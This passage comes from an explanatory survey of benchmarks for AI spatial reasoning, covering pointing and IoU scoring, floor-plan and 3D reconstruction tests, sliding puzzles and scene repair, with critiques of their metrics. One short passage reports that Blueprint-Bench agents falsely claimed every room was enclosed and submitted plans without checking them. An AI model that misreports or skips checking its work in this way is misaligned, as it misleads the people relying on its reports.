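There were only 53 mirrored pairs, so 1.9% is a single contradiction. Even so, the best models of late 2026 clearly don't share the incoherence of the small models in TableTest, at least when they are given the evidence.

Liu and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a symptom of error and not a separate failure, because no contradiction occurred when all the linked answers were correct. But this had to be true, since correct answers can't contradict each other. The low rates of contradiction may also be due to the models answering all the questions about a room in a single reply, which let them write down two distances and then compare the numbers. BedBench's trained model did very well at this kind of task when it had its own counts as text, but poorly when it had to answer from the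 images alone. To find out whether separate answers rest on the same picture of the scene, an evaluator should therefore ask the linked questions in separate conversations.

Consistency can't replace accuracy, either, since a model that always answered "2 m" would be perfectly consistent. In *Consistent Yet Wrong*, Bhat and Yamasaki (2026) showed models the same pair of objects from different viewpoints and asked for the distance between them. Many models gave answers that were far from the truth but stayed very stable even as the visual evidence changed.

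The formula for a consistency score can have a similar loophole. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, the 2024 study of viewpoints, measured whether a model treats "left" and "right" as opposites with

√( average of (p(left) + p(right) − 1)² )

where p(left) is the probability that the model accepts "to the left" for a scene, and p(right) is the same for "to the right". A score of 0 is best. If a model gives 0.9 and 0.1, the term for that scene is 0, as it should be. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5 because it has no idea, the term is also 0. Scores like this are informative only next to an accuracy score.

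Exact match over a group of linked questions gives no credit for a consistently wrong answer or for a lucky guess among several errors. However, it scores a single gold square mistaken for yellow the same as a complete failure. Evaluators can address this by also reporting how large the errors were.

### What they leave open

Visual question answering can determine a whole arrangement if it uses enough linked questions. On the 4-by-4 board, five questions are enough if each asks which square an object is on and the evaluator requires all five answers to be right. The counting argument is therefore a reason not to draw conclusions about a layout from a few yes/no answers, but it doesn't show that questions are useless for testing one.

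The evaluator decides which objects and relations to ask about, whereas someone tidying a desk has to work that out from the scene. The question "Is the phone in front of the laptop?" reveals that there is a phone and a laptop and that their relative depth matters. If no question mentions the keys on the same desk, a model can get full marks without detecting them.

A model that answers every question correctly may also be unable to use the facts together. It may look at the image again for each question and find only the relation it was asked about, without combining relations to work out, for example, where there is room for a plate. This hardly matters to a person who only wants to ask where the phone is, but it matters a great deal for a robot that has to put the plate down. The trained model in BedBench got the counts right and then failed to use them, which is a reason to test directly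 whether models can combine what they find.

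## Asking for a point, a map or a floor plan

An evaluator can ask the model to show an arrangement instead of answering questions about it. The reply is a grounded output, an answer tied to places in the image or scene, such as a point on the mug, a box around it, or a plan of the whole desk. A program can compare those places with the true ones to check whether the model was right and measure how far off it was.

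### Points and boxes

The evaluator asks for a point by writing "Point to the mug" and explaining the coordinate format. The reply might be [300, 450], where the first number is the distance from the left edge of the image, the second is the distance from the top, and each side is 1,000 units long. *LocateAnything* (2026) counts the point as correct if it falls inside the mug's outline or the box around it.

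Pointing also works for places that have no name. *UNITE* (2026) reproduces a request from the RefSpatial benchmark for a free spot midway between a blue bowl and a red bowl, with room for another bowl of similar size. A multiple-choice version would have to mark a few candidate spots, so the model would no longer have to find one itself. *GroundingPI* (2026) introduces a model that scored 76.0 on locating objects in RefSpatial and 75.0 on finding places to put things. GPT-6 Astra did better on both.

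Random guessing rarely succeeds on a pointing test. If a mug covers 2% of the image, a random point hits it 2% of the time. A fairer baseline is a model that recognises the objects but ignores the spatial part of the request. If the request is for the second from the left of four cups, pointing at a random cup succeeds 25% of the time, the same as guessing on a four-choice question.

A point in an image also leaves out depth. It gives the direction from the camera to the mug, but the mug could be 50 cm or 2 m away.

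A box adds the object's height and width in the image. Evaluators score it by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers

Suppose the true box around the laptop is 200 pixels wide, and the model's box is the right size but sits 50 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes overlap across 150 pixels and together span 250, so the IoU is 150 / 250, or 0.6. The same shift lowers the IoU much more for a small object. If the mug's box is 60 pixels wide, the overlap is 10 pixels and the span is 110, so the IoU is 0.09.

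The evaluator then chooses the IoU at which a box counts as correct. The laptop's box passes at 0.5, but at 0.95 a box of that width could be off by only about 5 pixels. This choice can change which model scores higher. On HumanRef, where a model draws boxes around the people who fit a description, *GroundingPI* lists 85.4 for Rex-Omni and 84.1 for SenseNova-Vision at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.95, SenseNova-Vision leads with 68.0 to Rex-Omni's 65.4.

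### Pointing and answering in the same scenes

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same models with questions and with pointing in *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*. Their images come from a household simulator, which supplies the exact shape and position of every object. They wrote 1,240 requests for a point and 1,082 four-choice questions for 14 tasks in which a robot must reach for an object or place it somewhere. A typical instruction refers to the second tool from the left. The strict score requires the point to lie in the target region, while the tolerant score also accepts small misses when the task is to reach for an object.

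| | Questions | Pointing, strict | Pointing, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.2% | 44.8% | 49.4% |
| Molmo2-4B | 53.0% | 26.8% | 39.5% |
| Molmo2-8B | 50.0% | 44.6% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.4% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 33.5% | 34.1% | 44.1% |

Chen and colleagues point out that the two Molmo2 models change places between questions and pointing. Molmo2-4B comes second on questions, 3 points ahead of the other model, but last in pointing, 18 points behind it. With about 1,000 questions, the 3-point difference could easily be luck, but the 18-point difference in pointing could not. So the questions barely separate the two models, even though one points far better than the other.

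Molmo2-4B's pointing score rises by almost 13 points under the tolerant rule and Qwen3.5-9B's by fewer than 5, so more of Molmo2-4B's errors were near misses. Multiple-choice scoring can't distinguish between a model that chose the wrong tool and one that chose the right tool but located it badly.

The pointing results cover only small models with downloadable weights, because the team wanted a model to build into a robot, and they include no human score. Point-Bench, an older pointing test, does have one. *MolmoPoint* (2026) reports that people averaged 89.1 in March 2026 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model made for robots, averaged 67.1. The gaps were widest in a category that *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes as following directional cues from a reference point. People scored 86.3 on it and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.0.

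### Drawing a map before answering

A point shows where one thing is. To test a model's understanding of a whole arrangement, the evaluator can ask for a map. With a typical prompt, *Spatial Harness* (2026) asks the model to combine all the views it has received, estimate each object's centre on a 10-by-10 grid seen from above, and return only the map.

From such a map, a program can read the left/right order, front/back order and relative distance for every pair of objects, which is 28 pairs for eight objects. Relations read off one map can't contradict one another, so the evaluator can't detect guesses by looking for contradictions and has to compare the map with the real scene.

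Yang and colleagues asked models to map the rooms in VSI-Bench and found that the models placed neighbouring objects well relative to each other but poorly within the room as a whole. A model might put the chair on the correct side of the table but both at the wrong end of the room, an error that questions about neighbouring objects would not reveal.

They also had the model draw a map and use it to answer. This improved its answers about distance, while asking for step-by-step reasoning in words had not helped on average. The map probably helped because it put the positions into text, where the model could compare numbers, as BedBench's trained model did with its own colour counts.

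The coarse grid limits how much a map can help. If a room is 6 m wide, each of the ten columns covers 60 cm. A map rounded to whole cells can't show which of two distances is shorter when they differ by 15 cm, the smallest difference VSI-Bench allows.

### Every object in metres

In *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the grid with measurements. Their benchmark, ReconSpatial, came out in November 2026 and has 840 reconstruction tasks based on photographs of rooms, tabletops and streets. The model receives two to eight views, the name of each object and a box marking that object in one view. It has to return every object's centre, dimensions and rotation in 3D, with lengths in metres and the origin directly below the first camera.

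Each reconstruction gets two scores. The structure score measures the relative layout, including which objects are neighbours and how they are ordered from left to right, front to back and top to bottom. The team corrects this score for chance by comparing it with random layouts. The metric score measures positions and sizes. The program first rescales the whole layout to fit the true one as well as possible, then checks positions and overlaps, and deducts points for the rescaling.

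| | Structure | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.4 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.3 | 41.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 68.5 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66.4 | 37.6 |

All 18 models scored higher on Structure than on Metric in all three kinds of scene. In one room, Qwen3.8-Max scored 75.7 on Structure but 5.3 on Metric, because it placed objects an average of 1.82 m from their true positions. That reconstruction would have done well on questions about left and right, but a robot that relied on it to locate objects would miss almost all of them.

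ReconSpatial also shows that models recognise a correct layout much more easily than they produce one. Wu and colleagues gave four models photographs of a scene and drawings of two layouts, one correct and one with the objects rearranged. The models chose the correct layout 95.0% to 97.5% of the time. But when GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the four, saw a drawing of its own reconstruction and could revise it, its Metric score stayed essentially the same. Choosing between two layouts is easy if the wrong one is clearly wrong, but these models would still have scored close to perfect on multiple-choice questions about layouts.

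In a separate task, the model planned a route across a room. The route had to end within a metre of a target without hitting furniture. The team compared plans made from the photographs alone with plans made with the model's own map or the true map.

| Successful routes | Photographs only | With its own map | With the true map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5% | 35.5% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.6% | 15.6% | 85.3% |
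| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.8% | 18.2% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9.5% | 11.0% | 66.2% |

Drawing a map first clearly helped GPT-6 Astra, as it had helped with distances in VSI-Bench. Qwen3.8-Max's gain was too small to establish with 346 routes. Being given the true map helped all four models far more than drawing their own, so most of the failures came from not knowing where things were. Only a test with separate map and route questions can show this.

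### From 20 photographs to a floor plan

*Blueprint-Bench 2*, a May 2026 benchmark from Andon Labs, requires a floor plan of a whole apartment. An AI agent, a model that can open files and run programs, works through 50 apartments one after another. For each, it looks at about 20 interior photographs and draws a plan showing the rooms, their relative sizes and the doors between them. It can take notes to use on later apartments.

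The first version of *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025) used a program to turn floor plans into data. Each drawing had to show walls as black lines, doors as green lines and a red dot in the middle of each room, with no gaps, windows or furniture. The program measured each room's area by filling the space outwards from the red dot until it reached a wall or a door, and it used green pixels in the walls to find which rooms were connected. The team had first tried having language models read the plans, but the models kept reporting connections between neighbouring rooms that had no door between them.

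The program then compares the plan with the true one on six measures:

| Component | Weight | What the program compares |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 50% | Which rooms are connected by a door |
| Degree similarity | 20% | How many doors each room has |
| Density | 10% | The share of all possible connections that exist |
| Room count | 10% | The number of rooms |
| Door count | 5% | The number of doors |
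| Door orientation | 5% | How many doors are horizontal and how many vertical |

Jaccard similarity is the same calculation as IoU, applied to two lists instead of two areas:

Jaccard similarity = connections found in both plans / connections found in at least one plan

Suppose an apartment has a hall with doors to the living room, the bedroom, the kitchen and the bathroom. The model draws the first three doors correctly but connects the bathroom to the bedroom instead of the hall. Three connections are in both plans, and five are in at least one of them, so the Jaccard similarity is 3 / 5, or 0.6.

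This contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to the composite score. The model has drawn the right number of rooms and doors, so it gets full marks for room count, door count and density. If the directions of the doors also match, these four components add another 0.30. Degree similarity adds somewhat less than its maximum of 0.20, because the hall has three doors instead of four and the bedroom has two instead of one. One misplaced door out of four therefore leaves a composite score between 0.60 and 0.80.

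The published score is lower because Andon Labs rescales it so that a random baseline gets 0 and a perfect plan gets 1. If the baseline were 0.40, a composite score of 0.70 would become (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.50. In the first version, the baseline came from plans that models drew without any photographs, in effect a blind test. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an outside description of the benchmark, adds that the scoring uses no AI judge and that results below the baseline appear as 0.

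The leaderboard had 34 models in late October 2026. These are some of the results:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| People (12 apartments) | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.544 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.419 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.362 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.265 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.145 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 0.000 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February, so the best score more than doubled in about eight months. Andon Labs fitted a line to the scores of the record-setting models and found that they rose by about 0.04 a month. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 did no better than the baseline, though its previous version had been among the best at pointing, so being good at pointing evidently doesn't guarantee a good floor plan.

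### What it means to match the human baseline

Gemini 4 Carbon equals the human baseline, but people drew only 12 apartments while the models drew all 50, so the human score depends partly on how hard those 12 were. Twelve apartments also leave a wide margin of error. If the scores for single apartments had a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% margin for the human score would be about 0.11 either way, and GPT-6 Astra's score would fall within it.

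A bigger problem is that the first version of the program couldn't identify which room was the kitchen, so it numbered the rooms by size. Suppose the hall in the example above is the fourth-largest room and the bathroom the fifth. If somebody draws all four doors correctly but makes the hall slightly smaller than the bathroom, the two rooms swap numbers. The true plan connects room 4 to rooms 1, 2, 3 and 5, but the drawing connects room 5 to rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4. The plans share only one of their seven distinct connections, the one between rooms 4 and 5, so the Jaccard similarity falls from 1 to 1/7, or 0.14.

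People lost points this way. Petersson and colleagues report that all the human plans had the right connections, but some ranked the rooms by size incorrectly. They suspect that another way of scoring would give people a much larger lead. The second version has the same six components and weights, and its human baseline also covers 12 apartments, so the 0.586 figure probably has the same weakness. Models can lose points for room sizes too, so the comparison isn't necessarily biased against people. But it can't show that Gemini 4 Carbon gets the connections right as often as people do. Andon Labs would have to publish the connection scores with the rooms matched by type to show that.

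The scoring also gives full marks to a mirror image. Andon Labs compares the plans in every rotation and reflection. Allowing rotations is fair, because photographs of an interior rarely show which way is north. But a mirrored plan describes a different apartment, where someone coming through the front door finds the kitchen on the wrong side. Excluding reflections wouldn't fix this, because a mirror image has the same connections, counts and sizes as the original. The program would have to compare where the rooms are.

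Distances hardly matter either. Half the score depends on which rooms share a door, and room shapes and wall lengths don't count at all. The four rooms around the hall could therefore be in almost any order with little effect on the score. Petersson and colleagues tried comparing points along the walls, but found that small mistakes then led to harsh and unpredictable penalties.

ReconSpatial's two scores detect different errors than this one does. The table shows how a layout scores when it is perfect apart from one change.

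| | Blueprint-Bench 2 | ReconSpatial, Structure | ReconSpatial, Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shifted to one side | No loss | No loss | Loss |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | No loss | Loss | Loss |
| Mirrored | No loss | Loss | Loss |
| Drawn at half size | No loss | No loss | Loss of a third |

A high score on Blueprint-Bench 2 is therefore good evidence that a model can work out from photographs which rooms connect. It is weak evidence that the model can tell left from right, which many spatial questions test, and no evidence that it can estimate sizes or distances in metres.

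The notepad makes the result harder to interpret. Andon Labs writes that the best models use it to record what they learn about typical apartment layouts. These notes could help a model draw a plausible plan without looking closely at the photographs, much as knowing the usual height of a refrigerator helps with questions about size. An evaluator could measure the effect by letting the model keep its notes from the first 49 apartments and draw the last one without photographs.

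### Drawing skill, coordinates and output format

A floor plan can also be bad because the model draws badly. In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, Gallagher (2026), who has a background as an architect, tested 13 models on technical drawing. Gallagher found that even the strongest models of spring 2026 produced crude and cartoonish drawings, while models from the summer and autumn drew much better. Scores on Blueprint-Bench 2 rose over the same months, and better drawing may explain part of that rise.

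Drawing is probably not the main difficulty in Blueprint-Bench 2, which requires only straight lines and dots. Andon Labs reports that all models scored about 90% on the number of rooms. The program can count rooms properly only if the dots are in place and the walls are closed, so most of the plans must have been readable. The weaker models fell behind on working out which rooms connect.

Format mattered more in the first version. GPT-4o left out the red dots, and the image generator NanoBanana kept adding furniture, so the program could not score their plans properly. An agent running Claude 4 Opus wrongly reported that every room was fully enclosed, and another, running GPT-5, submitted its plans without looking at them. These failures lowered the scores but don't show how well the models understood the apartments.

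Coordinates cause similar trouble because there is no common convention. ReconSpatial's prompts give positions in an image on a scale from 0 to 1,000, while *Dissecting Embodied Abilities in Multimodal Language Models through Skill-level Evaluation and Diagnosis* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 1. Other programs expect pixels. If a model gives the centre of a photograph as [500, 500] and the program reads this as pixels in an image 1,920 wide and 1,080 high, the point ends up well to the left of the centre. The axes vary too. In an image, y is the distance from the top, but in ReconSpatial's 3D boxes it is height, and in its route task it is the distance ahead. A model that confuses two of these conventions can score close to zero even if it has located every object correctly.

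Some errors come from the way language models write numbers. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) had models place furniture in rooms by giving coordinates. The coordinates took few distinct values, mostly multiples of 5 cm, and often disagreed with the models' own statements about which wall an object stood against. A Qwen model put 26% of the objects partly outside the room even when staying inside was the only requirement. The model may still have learned that furniture belongs inside a room. A multiple-choice question about the same room has the advantage of avoiding errors in writing coordinates.

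Evaluators can find many of these faults before they test a model. Wu and colleagues ran the true layouts through their scoring program and confirmed that the layouts scored 100 on both measures. They then swapped the objects' positions at random, which cut Structure to 8.7 and Metric to 23.2. Evaluators can also check the model's side of the test by asking it to point to a single large red dot on a white background. If it can't, the fault is probably in the coordinate convention or the instructions. It also helps to report unreadable replies separately. ReconSpatial's program gives a badly formatted answer zero instead of repairing it, and in an average score that zero looks the same as a layout with every object in the wrong place.

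## Having the model rearrange objects

In a rearrangement test, each reply moves an object and the model has to continue from the result, whereas drawing a floor plan takes one reply and changes nothing in the apartment. Rearrangement is therefore an interactive test, in which the model chooses actions, sees their effects and is scored on what it achieves. The usual score is the task success rate, the share of tasks whose final state meets the goal.

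### The observe-and-act loop

Mayer, Ballout and colleagues (2025), in *iVISPAR*, built such a test around a sliding puzzle. Coloured shapes stand on a board with four rows and four columns, with at most one shape on each square. An episode runs as a loop:

1. The program sends the model the instructions, a picture of the current board and a picture of the goal.
2. The model explains its reasoning and gives one command, such as "move blue sphere right".
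3. The program moves the sphere one square if the rules allow it, and otherwise leaves the board as it was.
4. The program sends a picture of the resulting board, and the loop repeats until the board matches the goal or the model has made 20 moves.

The model gets no credit for only one correct relation, such as placing the sphere to the left of the cube. Five objects have more than half a million possible arrangements on this board, and only one ends the episode successfully.

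But the model never has to consider the whole arrangement at once. It can find one object that is out of place, move it, and compare the two pictures again. The program also ends the episode automatically, so the model doesn't have to recognise that it has finished. Success is therefore good evidence that the model can locate each object and match it to its goal, but weaker evidence that it has combined the objects into one description of the board.

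### The 300 boards

Mayer and colleagues made 300 boards, three for each combination of 2 to 11 objects and a shortest solution of 2 to 11 moves. They computed the shortest solutions with A*, a standard search algorithm. Each model played every board once as a 3D image, once as a flat image from above, and once as text, for a total of 900 episodes per model.

The team chose boards on which no object has to detour around another, so the length of the shortest solution is the sum of the objects' distances from their goals. The order of moves can still matter, since a board with 11 objects has only five free squares, but most boards require little planning. A model that reads both pictures correctly can usually make progress by moving any misplaced object towards its goal.

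For comparison, a random player and 30 people also played. The random player chooses only among moves that change the board, so unlike a model, it can't waste a turn on an impossible command. The people typed the same kind of command as the models but played only the 3D form.

### One episode, move by move

Suppose the columns are a to d from left to right, and the rows are 1 to 4 from front to back. Three objects have to move:

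| Object | Start | Goal | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sphere | a2 | c2 | 2 |
| Red cube | b3 | b4 | 1 |
| Yellow cylinder | d1 | d2 | 1 |

The shortest solution has four moves. Here is how a model might solve the board in eight:

| Move | Command | Result | Class | Moves still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | move blue sphere right | Sphere to b2 | Effective | 3 |
| 2 | move red cube down | The sphere is in the way | Blocked | 3 |
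| 3 | move red cube left | Cube to a3 | Ineffective | 4 |
| 4 | move red cube right | Cube back to b3 | Effective | 3 |
| 5 | move red cube to b4 | Wrong command format | Illegal | 3 |
| 6 | move red cube up | Cube to b4 | Effective | 2 |
| 7 | move blue sphere right | Sphere to c2 | Effective | 1 |
| 8 | move yellow cylinder up | Cylinder to d2 | Effective | 0 |

After move 7, every left/right question has the same answer on the current board as on the goal board, but the puzzle still isn't solved.

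An effective move shortens the remaining solution by one move, and an ineffective move lengthens it by one. iVISPAR has two kinds of blocked move, one into an occupied square and one off the edge of the board. An illegal command breaks the required format. At the start of this episode, only three of the nine moves that would change the board are effective, so a player choosing among them at random would move away from the goal two times out of three.

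Many illegal commands suggest a problem with the instructions, while many blocked moves suggest that the model has misjudged where an object or its neighbours are. Ineffective moves are harder to interpret, because the model may have misread either picture or misunderstood a direction. iVISPAR prompts the model to list the objects' coordinates in every reply, so an evaluator could compare that list with the true positions to see whether the model had misread the board before it chose a bad move.

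Some errors also use up more moves than others. On the longest boards, which need 11 moves, a model can make nine blocked moves and still finish within 20. If its errors are all ineffective moves, it can make only four, because it has to undo each one.

### Measuring deviation from the shortest path

Success rates treat a model that ends one move short of the goal the same as one that never makes progress. Mayer and colleagues therefore also report the "step-deviation from optimal path". Their preprint defines it as

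deviation = moves still needed now − moves needed at the start

According to the text, zero means perfect play, but the formula doesn't give that result. On the example board, a perfect four-move solution scores 0 − 4 = −4, and so does the clumsy eight-move solution. The formula measures only progress towards the goal, so the number of moves doesn't affect the score.

The deviations in the preprint are all positive, so they can't be simple averages of this formula either. They look more like the number of moves still needed to reach the goal, averaged over an episode. The boards start an average of 6.5 moves from the goal, and the two models that solved almost none of the image boards have deviations between 6.5 and 6.8 on them. If this reading is right, perfect play would score between about 1.1 and 1.4, depending on whether the average includes the starting board. The best reported value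 is 1.44. The values can still rank the models, but they don't count wasted moves. Mayer and colleagues have released their code, so anyone can check how they calculated the measure.

A formula that does give zero for perfect play is

excess moves = moves made + moves still needed − moves needed at the start

For the eight-move solution, this gives 8 + 0 − 4 = 4. Each ineffective move adds two, each blocked or illegal move adds one, and effective moves add nothing. The formula also works for unfinished episodes.

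Another option combines efficiency with success. *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (2026) divides the length of the shortest solution by the number of actions taken and gives failed episodes a zero. The eight-move solution would score 4 / 8, or 0.5. This score suits someone who cares only about finished tasks, but it can't show how close a model came when it failed. Distance to the goal can show this, and Anand and Shareghi (2025) used it in *Cube Bench* to compare models on scrambled Rubik's cubes.

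### What the models of 2024 scored

All six models in iVISPAR date from 2024. The table shows the share of the 300 boards that each one solved.

| | 3D image | 2D image | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.67% | 89.67% | 45.33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.67% | 47.33% | 21.33% |
| GPT-4o | 9.33% | 37.33% | 6.00% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 1.67% | 9.42% | 19.33% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.67% | 1.33% | 22.67% |
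| Qwen2-72B | 0.67% | 1.67% | 15.33% |

On the 3D boards, the models generally did about as well as the random player. The preprint shows the human success rate only as a bar in a chart, without the number. In the version published in November 2025, Mayer and colleagues write that models "consistently fall short of human performance". People played only the 3D boards, so that comparison doesn't cover Claude's 89.67% on the flat ones.

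Illegal commands were rare, so the models mostly understood how to play. In 3D they made many ineffective moves, which Mayer and colleagues interpret as difficulty predicting what a move will do. Misreading where the objects are would produce the same pattern.

### What the three forms of the board isolate

All three forms use the same boards, rules and shortest solutions, and differ only in how the model receives the positions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solve rate was 61 percentage points higher with the flat images than with the 3D ones. It could plan the moves when given flat images, so most of its 3D failures must come from misreading the slanted view or misapplying "up" and "left" to it.

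Even the flat images have chess-style labels along the edges of the board and on the free squares, so a model could partly read off the coordinates. Claude's score of 89.67% with these labels may therefore overestimate how well it would do with an ordinary photograph of a board.

The results don't quite support using the text form as a test of planning without vision. If it were one, models should score at least as high on text as on images. The three downloadable models did, but the three commercial ones did much better with flat images. Mayer and colleagues suggest that training on 2D spatial tasks explains this. A picture also shows which way "up" is, which a list of coordinates doesn't show unless the instructions explain it. The image boards also got harder with more objects, whereas the text boards got harder with longer solutions.

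*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. The team drew four of its 17 interactive tasks with keyboard characters as an alternative to images. GPT-5 did better with text on most of the four, often with three to four times the success rate, which suggests that reading the image was its main difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one task, got worse on another and changed little on the other two. In a matchstick-equation puzzle, every model did better with the image, probably because drawing the digits with characters distorted them. A text version therefore tests planning alone only if the model can read it easily.

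### What the two-step memory may have cost

At each turn in iVISPAR, the model received the current board, the goal and only the last two steps, while people could remember the whole episode. Mayer and colleagues limited the models' history because long series of images tended to confuse them and cost more to run.

The puzzle doesn't strictly require memory, since the two pictures show everything a player needs to choose the next move, but memory helps a player who makes mistakes. Suppose a model misreads the square in front of the red cube as free and tries to move the cube there. Three turns later, it no longer has a record of the failure and may try again. It also can't use the results of ten moves to correct a wrong assumption about what "up" does.

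iVISPAR's limit on history probably hurt the models' performance only a little, judging by an experiment in VisGym. Wang and colleagues gave four models from 2025 only the current turn, the last two turns, the last four, or the full history. iVISPAR's limit falls between the two-turn and four-turn conditions. Averaged over four tasks, the models did best with about four turns and worse with the full history. On the sliding-block puzzle, the closest of these tasks to iVISPAR, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse as its history grew.

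The lack of written feedback may have mattered more. iVISPAR instructs the model to work out why a blocked move failed by comparing the earlier picture with the current one. VisGym normally reports in words that a move has hit a wall or an occupied square. When Wang and colleagues removed those messages from four tasks, the average success rate fell for all four models. Evaluators should leave such messages out if they want to test whether a model can see the results of its actions, but include them if they mainly want to know whether it can reach the goal, because many real interfaces report errors.

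### Newer models on puzzles and building tasks

Several generations of models have appeared since those tested in iVISPAR, and other tests give some idea of the progress. *ViSkill* (2026) includes Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. GPT-4o solved 43% of the Sokoban puzzles and GPT-5 solved 70%. Sokoban allows more final arrangements than iVISPAR because any box can go on any marked square, but a bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

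In simulated robot tasks from the same evaluation, the newer GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at placing objects (100% success versus 50%) but worse at swapping them (55% versus 94%). Most of the robot scores are multiples of one eighth, so some may come from as few as eight attempts.

Jigsaw puzzles show how models perform as the number of pieces grows. *Benchmark Results*, a small independent test, let models see the finished picture and their last three moves as they swapped pieces.

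| Pieces | GPT-5.2, pieces in place | GPT-5.2, puzzles solved | Gemini 3 Pro, pieces in place | Gemini 3 Pro, puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 96.7% | 95% | 93.3% | 85% |
| 12 | 93.5% | 85% | 85.8% | 62.5% |
| 16 | 76.9% | 40% | 71.9% | 25% |
| 25 | 46.4% | 0% | 49.2% | 10% |

On 16-piece puzzles, GPT-5.2 put about three-quarters of the pieces in the right place but finished only 8 of 20 puzzles. With so few puzzles, its true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. Both models ran at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might raise their scores.

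*JigShape* (2026) reports a similar gap for a newer model, GPT-5.5, which had to solve the jigsaw without being able to try moves and see the results. It placed 69.65% of the pieces correctly in 16-piece puzzles and solved 26.40% of the puzzles. With 64 pieces, it placed only 4.37% correctly. Its score on whole puzzles is lower than GPT-5.2's in the interactive test, but the puzzles were different, so the comparison can't show whether seeing the results of moves helps.

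In a jigsaw, every piece belongs in a fixed cell of a flat grid. Building with toy bricks is harder because the model has to choose the right brick and then give its exact position and orientation. *Brick-Composer* (2026) tests this step by step. Models got fewer than 1% of steps entirely right before special training and about 15% after it.

The strongest models of autumn 2026 may do much better at building. *RobotWorld* (2026) describes a run in which Astra controlled a robot and stacked coloured blocks in a set order. Astra first made three small movements to learn how the robot's commands related to the camera image, and finished in 635 of the 1,350 steps allowed. The team chose this run as one of four successes to illustrate, so it shows that the model can do the task but not how often it succeeds.

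### Repairing a scene over several rounds

All these puzzles have a definite finished state, and in iVISPAR and the jigsaw test the model can see it throughout. Someone tidying a room has no picture of the finished state and must decide what is wrong with the room. *SpatialAct* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, May 2026) tested models on this kind of task with 333 computer-generated scenes of furnished rooms or city blocks.

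The team began with clean scenes and added three kinds of errors: objects that overlap, objects that extend into a wall or a road, and objects that face the wrong way. At each turn, the model receives a view of the scene from above and another at an angle. It can move, rotate or resize objects by giving a command with a number, such as a distance or an angle. The simulator carries out the command and returns two new views, along with the original views and a list of the model's earlier actions. The model continues until it decides the scene is free of errors or reaches the limit of 30 turns.

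The main scores are the scene success rate, which is the share of scenes with no errors left, and the repair rate:

repair rate = (errors before − errors after) / errors before

If a room starts with five errors and the model fixes three but pushes a chair into a wall, the room ends with three errors and the repair rate is (5 − 3) / 5, or 0.4. A model that causes more errors than it fixes gets a negative score.

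| | Repair rate | Scene success | Turns that reduced errors | Stopped with errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.911 | 76.3% | no figure | no figure |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.411 | 20.6% | 29.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.208 | 3.8% | 22.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.088 | 0.9% | 17.6% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.035 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 92.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.032 | 0.9% | 5.5% | 92.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | −0.012 | 3.5% | 26.2% | 86.4% |
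| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.099 | 1.6% | 25.2% | 92.0% |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reduced the number of errors in a quarter of its turns but left the scenes worse overall. An evaluator who counted only the turns that reduced errors would have ranked it close to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The 56.6% reported for Gemini in the last column apparently counts only the scenes that the model itself ended with errors remaining. The formula that Liu and colleagues print counts every scene that ends with errors, which would give 79.4% (100% − 20.6%). If so, Gemini ran out of turns in about 23% of scenes, and when it chose to stop, the scene was correct only about a quarter of the time. iVISPAR can't reveal this weakness because its program ends the episode. Wang and colleagues also list stopping too early among the common failures in VisGym, where the model has to end each episode itself.

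The human scores come from seven people who had a better interface than the models. They could drag objects with a mouse and look at the scene from any side, while the models had two fixed views and had to give each movement as a number. Some of the gap may therefore be due to the interface. Even with these advantages, people left errors in almost a quarter of the scenes, so 100% may not be a realistic target.

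Wrongly turned objects were the easiest for models to fix, and conflicts with walls or roads were the hardest. Moving a sofa out of a wall can push it into a table, so the model has to account for several objects when deciding how far to move the sofa. Repair rates were also lower in scenes with more errors.

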